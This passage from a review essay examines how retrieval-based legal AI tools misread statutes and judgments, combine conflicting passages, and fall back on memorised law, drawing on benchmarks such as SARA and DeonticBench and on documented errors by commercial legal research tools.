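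They also showed that rewording the prompt could have as much effect as changing the network. When the prompt ended with a question ("What company developed iPhone?") instead of a repeated sentence, GPT-2 small gave the memorised answer in 49.8% of cases, up from 5%. The original intervention worked best on products whose names contain the answer, such as Microsoft Office 2007. On a second dataset, it had little effect on most topics, including one labelled "Law and Government". That dataset had only 228 usable prompts, and even the legal ones tested one-word facts.

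In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) dispute the idea that an attention head has a fixed role. In Gemma-2b, removing one head made the answer in the prompt 13 percentage points more likely when the contradiction was a single sentence, but 17 points less likely when it was a coherent paragraph. The effect reversed in this way for two of the four most influential heads. Changing more heads could also weaken the effect. When the contradiction was a coherent paragraph, changing the top three heads raised the probability of the memorised answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

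A legal RAG prompt is much closer to the paragraph than to the single sentence, so attention heads identified using capital cities might have the opposite effect there. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports a related result for conflicts between two memorised facts, which could arise in a model that has learned two versions of a statute. One of its interventions worked better when the researchers excluded heads that contributed strongly to both answers.

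The finding that copying is easier to induce than recall has better support. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) averaged a model's internal states when it was given a relevant sentence and when it was given an irrelevant one, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while the model answered. In three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, inducing copying took a tenth of the strength needed to restore recall. Restoring recall worked only at the position of the false answer and made the output less fluent. That copying is easier to induce is mildly encouraging for law, where the aim is usually to make the model use the text.

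The broadest replication, *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), covers 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In every model family, the memorised answer and the answer in the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. Which answer the model preferred depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Qwen3-14B never preferred the memorised capital when the prompt ended in a plain question, but preferred it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". One prompt is therefore not enough to measure how strongly a model relies on its memory.

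### From capital cities to statutes

None of these experiments used a statute, and the models are much smaller than those in current legal products. In the *Task Matters* tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2 also lost accuracy when passages contradicted its memory. But its weights are not public, so outside researchers can't check whether the same mechanisms are responsible.

Most of the prompts are also short. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted at most 1,024 tokens between the false statement and the question, while the generators in Das and colleagues' legal tests received ten passages of 600 tokens each. Even small additions had inconsistent effects. Adding 128 tokens about plant cells raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 39 percentage points in one Ministral model. Augenstein reports that models are less faithful to long contexts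 and that knowledge conflicts are rare in text that real searches retrieve. Such conflicts may be more common in searches for recently amended law.

Answering a question about a statute also takes several steps, which in M's case range from finding the current section 574b to deciding that an email counts as text form. The old law could interfere at any step, but comparing the logits of "valid" and "invalid" at the end would show only the outcome. Researchers could learn more by stopping the answer after "the objection must be in" and comparing the logits of "text" and "written", with and without the current section in the prompt. They could do this with an open model for many amended provisions, though it would test only the first steps.

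Once a model has put "written form" in its answer, copying heads could repeat the phrase in later sentences. This might help explain why models stick to an earlier answer in a conversation, but these experiments don't test this explanation.

The internal evidence mainly supports the first of the three explanations for contradictions, that what the model learned in training overrides the retrieved text. Recall from training and copying from the text contribute to the same logits, and in small models, changing a few attention heads can reverse the result.

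This research hardly addresses misreading, because a model can copy "text form" correctly and still treat it as requiring a signature. Fouilhé and colleagues came closest to testing comprehension when they changed the prompt to state that the capital is *not* London. Pythia-12B then preferred London 42 percentage points less often, but the change had little effect on Pythia-160M, the smallest model, which was apparently copying the word regardless of what the sentence meant. In an experiment that measures only copying, that would count as successful use of the context.

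*ReDeEP* can also miss errors that come from combining the wrong passages. If the generator takes the signature requirement from section 568 and applies it to M's objection, it is copying from the prompt, so the context score would probably be high and the memory score low. The detector would then tend to rate the answer as truthful.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested simple distractors by adding true statements about the capitals of other countries. These made nearly all the Pythia models less likely to use the capital in the key statement, especially when that statement was in the middle. With 512 tokens of distractors, Pythia-1.4B preferred that capital in 29.6% of cases when the key statement came first and in 7.8% when it was in the middle. Section 568 is a different kind of distractor because it offers another form requirement for the same dispute, whereas sentences about France or Japan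 don't offer another capital for Poland.

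## How do models misread a provision that is in front of them?

Some models miss even a plain "not", as Pythia-160M did in the capital-city tests. Legal tools built on far larger models make similar mistakes with statutes and judgments, and outdated memory isn't necessarily a cause.

Many of the documented examples come from the commercial tools that Magesh and colleagues tested in spring 2024. These examples show what kinds of misreading occur, but not how often current products misread, and some of the errors may have causes other than misreading.

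### Conditions lost and conditions added

US courts normally exclude statements made outside the courtroom as hearsay. The Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for what dying people say about the cause of their death, but only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases. The tool Ask Practical Law AI treated this limit as a description of how the exception is usually used. It said that homicide was the common use and that the exception could in theory apply to any case. A lawyer who relied on that answer in a robbery trial would be wrong.

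Omitting two or three words can have the same effect. In one of the Canadian answers that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, "must do so if requested" became "must do so", which imposes the duty even when nobody has asked.

Models also add conditions. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for certain wrongs, including assaults by federal law enforcement officers. According to Ask Practical Law AI, this applies only if the officer was acting to search, seize evidence or make an arrest. But the practice article the tool cited, citing the 2013 Supreme Court decision *Millbrook v. United States*, states that the wrongful act "need not occur while the officer is searching, seizing, or arresting". The extra condition may have come from the Act's definition of a law enforcement officer, which covers officers with the legal power to search, seize evidence or make arrests. The tool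 apparently confused having that power with using it at the time. Under its version, a prisoner assaulted by a guard, as the plaintiff in *Millbrook* claimed to be, could lose the case.

### An exception to an exception

Suppose the fictional harbour act contains this section:

> (1) The harbour master may reassign a berth that has been empty for more than 60 days.
> (2) Subsection (1) does not apply if the owner gave notice of the absence.
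> (3) Subsection (2) does not apply if the owner owes berth fees.

Let *E* mean that the berth has been empty for more than 60 days, *N* that the owner gave notice and *F* that the owner owes fees. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the harbour master may reassign the berth if

*E* ∧ ¬(*N* ∧ ¬*F*)

Two owners, Ada and Ben, have each been away for 75 days and each gave notice. Ada owes fees and Ben does not.

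| How the model reads the section | Ada's berth | Ben's berth |
|---|---|---|
| All three subsections | Can be reassigned | Safe |
| Without (3) | Safe (wrong) | Safe |
| Without (2) and (3) | Can be reassigned | Can be reassigned (wrong) |
| With "owes" in (3) read as "does not owe" | Safe (wrong) | Can be reassigned (wrong) |

In Ada's case, subsection (1) alone allows the harbour master to reassign the berth, (2) prevents it and (3) allows it again. A model that ignores both exceptions therefore gets her case right by luck, but testing it on Ben's case as well reveals the mistake. If the system split the section before the search and never retrieved subsection (3), the model would wrongly conclude that the harbour master cannot reassign the berth in Ada's case, without having misread anything.

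### Reversed negations

*Robers v. United States* (2014) concerned a man convicted of mortgage fraud. Offenders must repay what their victims lost, minus the value of any part of the property that the victim gets back. The Supreme Court held that a bank does not get "property" back when it takes over the house that secured the loan, because the property it lost was money. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research stated that *Robers* had established the opposite, that taking over the collateral counts as a return of part of the loan. If a house was worth $200,000 when the bank took it over but later sold for $150,000, the tool's rule would reduce what the offender owes by $50,000 too much.

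In two other cases where Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of the holding, it presented the trial court's conclusion as that of the appeal court that had overturned it. One was a California case about a ban on running a grocery store in a building, and the other was an Alaska case about emotional harm from a misdiagnosis. An appeal judgment must describe the decision it overturns, so both conclusions are likely to appear in the same document. An apparent missed "not" may therefore be a mistake about which court reached which conclusion.

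That explanation doesn't obviously fit the Canadian answer that cited a judgment on solicitor-client privilege for the opposite of what the court said. Zhao and colleagues call this error an accidental negation. The privilege protects communications between lawyers and their clients, so a client who relied on the answer might hand over protected documents.

Sometimes a model keeps a negation but weakens it. Another Canadian answer replaced "shall not" with "may not". Lawyers often use "may not" for a prohibition, but a lay reader could take "the landlord may not enter" to mean that the landlord might decide not to enter.

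### Arguments mistaken for rulings

Judgments contain many statements that the court does not endorse. In *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007), a user of the virtual world Second Life sued Linden, the company that runs it. The judgment recounts that "Linden announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection" for what they created there. Westlaw's tool reported that the court itself had recognised this protection. Magesh and colleagues point out that the passage the tool cited shows the mistake, because it attributes the statement to Linden.

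The tool made a similar mistake about a federal statute on supervision after prison. It cited a case as recognising that the statute was unconstitutional, but the appeal court in that case had rejected a defendant's argument to that effect. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited the case in which the state's supreme court struck that law down. One Canadian answer presented a minority opinion in the Supreme Court of Canada as the majority's.

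A German statute contains no such arguments, but a legal RAG system often retrieves judgments along with the statute. A judgment in a case like M's might first set out the landlord's argument that an objection needs a signature and then reject it. A model that mistook this argument for the court's view would quote the judgment accurately but wrongly tell M that a signature is required.

### Small words and numbers

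A declaration has to meet every condition in section 126b to count as text form. If a model reads the conditions as joined by "or" instead of "and", an anonymous note would be enough. Reading "or" as "and" is just as serious where a statute lists alternatives, because a person who meets only one of them would appear to fall short.

Models can misread thresholds in the same way. US tax law imposes a 20% penalty on a "substantial" understatement of tax. For an individual, an understatement is substantial if it is more than $5,000 and also more than 10% of the tax due. Someone who owes $30,000 and understates it by $4,000 doesn't meet this test, because $4,000 is less than $5,000. A model that treats either threshold as enough would wrongly add an $800 penalty, because $4,000 is more than 10% of the tax due ($3,000).

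Even counting days takes legal knowledge. If Ada's boat leaves on 1 June and returns on 31 July, the berth has been empty for 61 days if both dates count, 60 if only one counts and 59 if neither does. Only 61 exceeds the 60 days in the harbour act. Legislatures often put the counting rule far from the deadline. In Germany, section 187(1) of the Civil Code excludes the day of the event that starts a period, and most provisions that set the deadlines it affects don't mention it.

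### Definitions and cross-references

A legal definition can conflict with everyday usage. For US federal income tax, a person who is legally separated under a court decree counts as unmarried, although many people would still call that person married. A couple who marry on 31 December generally count as married for the whole year. A model that applies the ordinary meaning of "married" may choose the wrong tax rates even if its calculations are correct.

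A model following a cross-reference has to find the right clause before it can interpret it. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) gave GPT-3, an early language model, the tax code's list of relatives who can qualify as dependants. Subparagraph (C) covers a father or mother, and (D) covers a stepfather or stepmother. The researchers asked whether Alice, who had married Bob's father, was related to Bob under (C). GPT-3 correctly identified Alice as Bob's stepmother but applied (C) instead of (D) and answered yes.

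### Early tests with tax law and invented statutes

The question about Alice comes from SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), a test set published in 2020. It contains nine sections of the US tax code and 376 short cases about imaginary taxpayers. In 276 cases, the model has to decide whether a statement follows from the facts and the law, and in the other 100 it has to calculate the tax. The sections were edited to remove ambiguity, then translated along with the cases into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. The Prolog version answers every question correctly, so each question has a definite answer.

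Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 100 of the yes-or-no cases. In the best of their ten set-ups, which included the relevant section in the prompt, it got 71 right. Without the statute, the same set-up got 38 right, fewer than the 50 it would have got by always giving the same answer. The text clearly helped, but the model still got more than a quarter of the cases wrong. Asking it to reason step by step raised the score in one set-up that included the statute and lowered it in another.

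To rule out reliance on memory, the researchers also wrote statutes using invented words. In one, a "rolang" is any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse". Subsection (b) defines a soultratessly, and subsection (c) defines a parkinse, which includes any "portle". When told that Alexis was a portle, GPT-3 restated all three definitions almost correctly but then connected that fact to the wrong clause, concluding that subsection (b) applied to Alexis instead of (c).

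Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) then tested even simpler skills in *BLT* (Basic Legal Text). In its eleven tests, models must find the words at a given citation, the citation for given words, or the place where a statute defines a term. A paralegal should get nearly everything right. With short prompts, GPT-4 averaged 92.5%, GPT-4o 94.4% and Claude 3.5 97.0%. GPT-4o still failed on 13% of questions about single pages of witness testimony with only 15 numbered lines. For example, it returned line 6 of one page when asked for line 7.

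In one *BLT* test, a model must return the text of a US federal provision that has been slightly altered, by changing a number or cross-reference or by swapping "and" with "or" or "shall" with "may". A model that recites the provision from memory will return the old wording, so it should do worse than on the same test with unaltered text. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 scored the same on both versions, at 93% and 97% respectively. Only GPT-4-turbo did clearly worse with the altered text, at 77% against 84%, and about 7 of its 100 answers seem to have reproduced the original wording. Most of the remaining mistakes therefore came from finding or copying the wrong text, not from memory. But *BLT* tests only whether a model can find and copy a provision, which is much easier than applying it.

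### Reasoning models

Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compared four reasoning models with ordinary chat models on SARA's 100 tax calculations. Every prompt contained all nine sections, and only answers correct to the dollar counted.

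| Chat model | Correct | Reasoning model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32 billion parameters) | 13 | R1-Distill Qwen | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 9 | R1-Distill Llama | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 | DeepSeek-R1 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | o3 | 56 |

The two models in each of the first three rows share a base model, so most of the improvement probably comes from reasoning training. OpenAI has not confirmed how GPT-4.1 and o3 are related. GPT-5 got 76 right.

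Jurayj and colleagues also asked each model every question twice and accepted an answer only if the two attempts agreed. GPT-5 gave the same wrong amount twice on 9 of the 100 questions. Random arithmetic slips would seldom produce the same figure twice, so most of these 9 errors are probably consistent misreadings of the law or the facts, unless the answer key is wrong.

SARA's yes-or-no questions are easier. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.8% on them in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (2025), and Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.9% in *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026). But SARA has been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen it in training.

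To estimate this, Kordjamshidi and colleagues showed each model several versions of a SARA case and asked it to pick the original. They then corrected the share of right answers, *p*ₒ, for the share expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it always recognises the original. Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 0.90 and GPT-4.1 between 0.31 and 0.37.

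The researchers then changed numbers in the facts, in the law or in both. For the yes-or-no questions that involve calculation, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Original | Facts changed | Law changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 84 | 85 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |

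Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that memorised test material had inflated the original scores. This is plausible, especially because GPT-4.1, which recognised little of the test, scored no lower when the numbers changed. But the results don't show that models keep applying the real tax code when the law in front of them has been changed. If they did, changing the law should lower their scores more than changing the facts, but the two changes lowered GPT-5's score by exactly the same amount.

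The altered questions may also be partly at fault. Nine of the twelve models scored between 83% and 86% in both middle columns, although they differ greatly in ability and in how much of SARA they recognised. Such a narrow range could mean the strong models all failed the same faulty or unusually difficult questions. The researchers generated the new answer key by running the Prolog rules and checked only some of the new cases by hand. Where they changed the facts, they also made the false statements differ from the correct tax by only 1% to 5%, so a small calculation error could change the answer.

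The drop was much smaller when models had to calculate the tax themselves. GPT-5 went from 80% to between 74% and 77%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 81% to between 73% and 75%. Paraphrasing the cases that needed no calculation made little difference to most models; GPT-5, for example, scored 90% before and after.

In another part of the study, the models only translated the facts of each case into Prolog, and a program with human-written rules calculated the tax. GPT-4o got 82% of the tax amounts right this way, compared with 10% by itself. It could evidently extract the facts, so most of its errors came from applying the rules and doing the arithmetic.

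### Which mistakes remain on hard questions?

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), a successor to SARA, is much harder. The researchers combined 6,232 tasks on taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration and housing law, then selected the most difficult. On the 35 hard tax calculations, o3 scored highest, at 44.4%, by translating both the law and the facts into a program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest among models that answered directly, at 41.2%. This selection partly explains the low scores, and with only 35 questions the margins of error are about 15 percentage points either way.

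The benchmark is more useful for showing what kinds of mistakes are left. Dou and colleagues examined the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 all got wrong on every attempt, and compared the models' programs with correct ones. The table gives the results for programs written without worked examples:

| Task | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Wrong calculation or threshold | Programming error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
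| Tax amounts | 35% | 52% | 13% | none |
| Tax, yes or no | 47% | 42% | 12% | none |
| Housing law | 93.5% | none | none | 6.5% |

A "wrong rule" error can mean using the wrong statute or subsection, as when GPT-3 confused parents with step-parents, or misunderstanding who qualifies. "Wrong facts" includes errors about who depends on whom or whether a taxpayer files as married. So when these models failed at tax calculations, they had often applied the wrong clause or misunderstood the family's circumstances, and arithmetic was seldom the reason.

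The housing figure is less reliable than it looks, because the questions come from Housing Statute QA and some of the "wrong rules" may be reasonable answers to questions the attached statutes don't settle. The percentages also describe programs, not legal advice in prose. A model writing a program has to commit to one version of every condition, while in prose it can be vague about a condition it has misunderstood.

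The newest models in these tests date from late 2025, and later ones may do better. GPT-3's mistakes with tiny invented statutes are now mainly of historical interest. The 2026 results suggest that the remaining difficulty is combining many conditions correctly, since changing both the law and the facts usually lowered GPT-5's score more than changing either one alone.

### Misreading or legal disagreement?

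Real statutes have no Prolog program to settle every dispute, so courts sometimes have to decide what a word means. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were vegetables under a customs law. Botanically they are fruit, but the Court followed everyday usage and called them vegetables. A model that gave "vegetables" its botanical meaning would have reached the wrong result even though it had read the text accurately.

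Judges can disagree even about what "and" means. A US sentencing law lets judges go below certain minimum sentences if a defendant "does not have" (A), (B) and (C), which are three kinds of criminal record. This could disqualify defendants who have any of the three, or only those who have all three. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court chose the stricter reading by six votes to three. Before that decision, it would have been unfair for a benchmark to mark either answer as a misreading.

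Two of the commercial tools' errors also match positions that a lawyer could once have defended. Until *Millbrook*, a federal appeals court applied much the same search-or-arrest condition that Ask Practical Law AI added, and before *Robers*, appeals courts disagreed about collateral. The cause of these errors is less certain because the tools may have learned the older views from texts written before the Supreme Court ruled.

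These are still clear errors, because each answer misrepresented its source. Westlaw's tool credited the view that collateral counts as returned property to the decision that rejected it, when it could have stated that courts once held that view. Whether an answer describes its source correctly is separate from whether its interpretation of the law is defensible. An answer can disagree with a judgment and still describe it accurately, but if it attributes its own view to a judgment that rejects it, the judgment contradicts that claim, even if the legal argument is good.

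Inference is harder to classify. In one Canadian case, the retrieved document gave an estate's executor or administrator the power to bring lawsuits for the estate. The model inferred that nobody else could. Zhao and colleagues classed this as outside knowledge, since the document did not state it. Yet lawyers have long argued that naming one thing implies excluding others, and courts sometimes accept the argument. The model's conclusion was strictly unsupported but did not contradict the document. The model would have done better to present it as an inference.

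Magesh and colleagues note that many legal questions have no single clear answer. Researchers who test models on real statutes could separate misreading from legal disagreement by asking several lawyers to interpret each provision before they see the model's answer. If the lawyers agree, an answer that contradicts them is probably a misreading. If they disagree, scorers should accept any of their readings and check only whether the model describes the text and the dispute accurately.

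## How do answers go wrong by combining passages?

A model can read every passage in its prompt accurately and still give the wrong answer, because it applies a rule from one passage where another passage governs. Suppose the fictional harbour act lets the harbour master reassign a berth that has been empty for more than 60 days, and Clara's boat has been away for 45. Her berth is safe. But a search for rules on empty berths could return several other passages along with the right one:

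| Other passage in the prompt | Why it does not govern | Answer if the model relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| The act's previous version: "more than 30 days" | The current version has replaced it | The berth can be reassigned |
| The neighbouring state's act: "more than 40 days" | It applies in another jurisdiction | The berth can be reassigned |
| A harbour office leaflet: "after about six weeks" | A leaflet cannot change an act | The berth can be reassigned |
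| A fishing act that defines "empty" as "without a licensed fishing vessel" | The definition applies only within that act | The berth can be reassigned, because Clara's boat has no fishing licence |

All four answers contradict the governing act, which is in the prompt. But each also has some support in the prompt, so a program that only checks whether any passage supports the answer would accept all four.

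### Overruled decisions

In case law, the misleading passage is often in the same document as the governing one. In *Arturo D.* (2002), the Supreme Court of California allowed police to search a car without a warrant for identification documents that the driver had failed to produce. The court overruled that decision in *People v. Lopez* (2019). Lexis+ AI stated the old rule, described *Arturo D.* as an example of it and cited *Lopez* in support. Magesh and colleagues point out that this presents *Arturo D.* as good law based on the case that overruled it. The tool could have found the old rule in *Lopez* itself, since courts normally describe the decisions they overrule.

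The same tool made a similar mistake with the Missouri camping law. It described the offence using the facts and analysis in *Byrd v. State* (2023), but left out the result, which was that the court struck down the whole act containing the offence. The court did so because Missouri's constitution limits each bill to a single subject, a rule unrelated to whether a state may ban camping. A passage describing the offence may therefore contain no sign that the offence no longer exists.

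Westlaw's tool confused two decisions by the same court in one case. US federal appeals usually go to a panel of three judges, but a larger group of the court's judges, sitting "en banc", can rehear a case and overrule the panel. In a case about interest on client money that lawyers hold in pooled accounts, a Ninth Circuit panel held that using the interest for charitable purposes was automatically a taking of the clients' property under the Fifth Amendment. The en banc court rejected the automatic rule and looked at the circumstances instead. Westlaw's tool stated the panel's ruling correctly but attributed it to the en banc court.

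A model can also give a lower court's decision too much weight. Lexis+ AI incorrectly stated that the Eleventh Circuit had not settled what employees must prove about causation when they claim retaliation for taking family or medical leave. It cited a recent Eleventh Circuit decision alongside older lower-court rulings that used a different test, but the Eleventh Circuit decision was controlling.

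In another case the model gave a general rule without its local exception. Ask Practical Law AI answered that, in the Fifth Circuit, someone under a domestic-violence restraining order can be barred from buying a gun. The article it cited describes the federal ban but also reports that the Fifth Circuit had held it unconstitutional, so the answer misrepresented both the article and the law at the time. The answer would be right today, because the US Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit in June 2024, soon after the test.

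A later test by Zhang and colleagues, which Prior and colleagues summarise, suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to these 2024 products. Language models working with long documents were markedly better at handling modern overruling decisions than nineteenth-century ones. They also did worse when more years separated the overruling decision from the one it overruled.

### When only part of the rule arrives

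Lexis+ AI retrieved *Lopez*, but its generator's prompt may have included only the paragraph that describes *Arturo D.* and not the one that overrules it.

The same problem affects statutes. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives an example from Article 150 of Brazil's constitution. A user asks whether Brazilian law exempts religious organisations from taxes, and the search returns item VI(b), which reads "religious entities and temples of any cult, including their assistance and charitable organizations." This fragment names some organisations but contains no rule. The article's opening words name the public bodies it restrains, and item VI forbids those bodies to tax the groups listed below it. A generator that receives only the fragment has to infer the missing text or supply it from training.

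The system may lose the rest of the article because it cuts the text in the wrong place, or because it records that the fragment belongs to Article 150 but doesn't use that information when it assembles the prompt. Operators often try to avoid the first problem with longer or overlapping passages. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (de Martim, 2025) points out that these methods only bring in nearby text. They can add irrelevant text and still miss a heading or governing clause many pages away that limits the rule. Storing whole articles doesn't help when the definition or exception is in a different article.

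A rough calculation shows how quickly the gaps add up. If an answer depends on *k* separately stored passages, and the retriever finds each with probability *r*, independently of the others, then

P(complete rule) = *r*ᵏ

If a question requires a rule, an exception and a definition, and the retriever finds each with probability *r* = 0.9, the chance of finding all three is 0.73. More than a quarter of such questions would reach the generator without at least one passage it needs. This calculation assumes that the retrievals are independent and equally likely to succeed, but exceptions may be harder to find than rules. For example, someone asking about an absent boat would probably not mention unpaid berth fees, even if the fees decide the case. A benchmark that counts retrieval as successful whenever the main rule is present will count the resulting errors against the generator.

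*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) measures this problem on a small scale, using the Korean law on which companies count as small or medium-sized. When the legislature amends the law, it puts transitional provisions in an addendum, so the main text alone may not settle which version applies to a company. For a decision date in each of twelve years, a retriever that followed the act's structure and versions and included the addenda found both required provisions every time. Retrieval by date alone found half of the required provisions, and a structural search of the current text found a quarter. But the perfect score depended on a short list of required provisions, and in a further check, the retriever's method of choosing addenda had a recall of only 52%.

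### When passages disagree

If the retriever delivers both the governing passage and a conflicting one, the generator has to choose. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, tested this choice with general-knowledge questions. Each prompt contained ordinary text, based on Wikipedia, and facts written as triples, such as "(Roma, filmPlace, Colonia Roma)". For 802 questions, either source was enough to find the answer. The researchers then replaced the facts in one source with plausible false ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one:

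| Model | Sources agree | False triples, true text | True triples, false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.2 | 36.4 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 32.7 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3 | 32.1 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4 | 30.3 | 53.4 |

GPT-5.1 was somewhat better than GPT-3.5 at resisting false text, but no better at resisting false triples. Models that answered directly tended to follow the triples, while instructions to reason step by step could shift their answers towards the text. The format of a source seems to have affected their answers more than its reliability did. If the same happens with legal sources, a model might follow a one-line summary in a practice guide rather than the longer statute that the summary misstates.

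The test was harder than most legal conflicts in one respect, because the sources had no dates or official status to show which was right. The models could use only their own knowledge or clues in the wording. An answer that reported both versions would also have failed, although a lawyer might find it useful. In law, a date or the name of a court often shows which passage prevails, if that information stays with the passage when the document is split.

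An outdated document can lead a model to answer a question incorrectly even when it answers correctly without the document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested twelve models on facts that had since been reversed, in fields including medicine, software, law and policy. Without documents, GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly. Adding a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The effect was also substantial in law and policy, and larger models were not systematically more resistant.

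The study shows the danger of retrieving only an old statute. It doesn't show how often a model would follow an old statute over a current one in the same prompt, because the document conflicted with the model's memory, not with another passage. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* found that larger models did better if the prompt stated when the old evidence had stopped applying. A statute's text often omits that information.

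### A study in which better retrieval went with worse answers

If extra passages can mislead, a more thorough search might make answers worse. In *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Kim and Lee (2025) report such a correlation. They used 1,039 questions that the public had sent to South Korea's Ministry of Economy and Finance, along with the officials' replies. They combined three retrievers, two rerankers and two generators (GPT-4o and the Korean model EXAONE-3.5) into twelve systems. In each system, the retriever selected 200 passages, the reranker sorted them, and the generator received the top 20.

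Kim and Lee measured the search in two ways. Recall@200 is the share of the provisions cited in the official reply that appear among the 200 passages. NDCG@20 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant provisions are near the top of the final 20. For each system, they fitted the model

log[P(correct) / (1 − P(correct))] = β₀ + β₁ · Recall@200 + β₂ · NDCG@20

Kim and Lee fitted similar models for whether the conclusion matched the official one and whether the answer was definitely wrong. Better ranking was associated with better answers. In one GPT-4o system, the odds of a correct answer were about five times higher with a perfect ranking than with the worst possible one, but 73% lower with full recall than with no recall. They conclude that retrieving too much can overload the generator.

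The design can't support that explanation, because the generator always received 20 passages. Raising Recall@200 did not make the prompt longer. A provision ranked 150th was not in the prompt, so it could neither improve nor worsen the answer.

The regression also compares questions with the same NDCG@20. If two questions have equally good rankings but one has higher recall, the retriever probably found extra provisions for that question which the reranker then left out of the top 20. This could happen more often with questions that involve many provisions, or provisions whose relevance is hard to recognise, and such questions may be harder to answer anyway. A negative coefficient for recall could therefore reflect the difficulty of the question or a failure of the reranker.

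The evidence for a negative effect is also weak. Of the 36 coefficients for recall, four are significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. All four indicate worse answers, as do most of the others, but these results aren't independent because they come from the same questions. The evidence on ranking is stronger, with 18 of 36 coefficients significant and all 18 favourable. Results for the whole systems also show no penalty for thorough retrieval. GPT-4o answered 12.5% to 13.8% of the questions correctly, whichever retriever it used.

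Two more problems limit what we can learn from the study. For more than half the questions, the retrievers found none of the relevant provisions in the top 200, which means much of the variation comes from whether they found any relevant provision at all. GPT-4o also judged all the answers, including its own. The researchers asked it to compare each answer with the official reply twice, in opposite orders, and its verdicts were inconclusive for 43% to 61% of the RAG answers.

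The same judge attributed about 72% of GPT-4o's errors to misinterpretation and 27% to retrieval. The judge's prompt contained the question and the two answers but not the retrieved passages, so it couldn't check whether the generator had received the right law. The percentages are therefore poor evidence that the generator was usually at fault.

A better test would give the same generator the same governing provision with 5, 20 or 50 other passages. Leung and colleagues' results outside statutory law are evidence against a general rule that more context makes answers worse. Their system made fewer errors when they improved how they split the text and gave the generator more passages.

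### Distractors, order and length

Adding irrelevant passages can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the kind of passage. Kim and Lee cite a 2024 study by Cuconasu and colleagues as evidence that irrelevant material can improve accuracy, while Magesh and colleagues cite it as evidence that distracting documents reduce accuracy. Both are right, because the study found that random documents could help, while documents that resembled the question without answering it did harm. A legal search is designed to return passages that resemble the question, so the irrelevant ones it returns will mostly be the harmful kind.

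Shorter passages leave less room for distractors. Kim and Lee also cite a legal benchmark in which short snippets worked better than whole documents. But shorter passages are more likely to separate a rule from its exception, so no single length is ideal for every statute.

The order of the passages also matters, because models tend to use information near the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. Many systems use a language model to rerank the search results, which can introduce a bias towards new law. Prior and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fang and colleagues added invented publication dates to otherwise unchanged passages, and the rerankers moved the passages with more recent dates up. For the blood sample of March 2017, such a reranker could place the governing version of the statute below the one that replaced it.

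In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of length by putting filler between the information needed to answer a question and the question itself. The tasks were simple sums, math word problems, multiple-choice questions and programming. The researchers first checked separately whether the models could still find the information. With about 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

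The first filler was a set of essays, which might distract a model. The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, which left the distance between the information and the question as the only difference from a short prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 7,500 tokens of filler, slightly more than the 6,000 tokens of law that Das and colleagues gave their generators.

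| Model and filler | Sums | Word problems | Multiple choice | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, masked | −35.0 | −3.3 | −15.9 | −22.0 |
| Mistral 7B, masked | −11.0 | −4.8 | −7.5 | −8.5 |
| GPT-4o, blank spaces | 0.0 | −7.0 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0, blank spaces | 0.0 | +7.7 | −3.0 | −11.0 |

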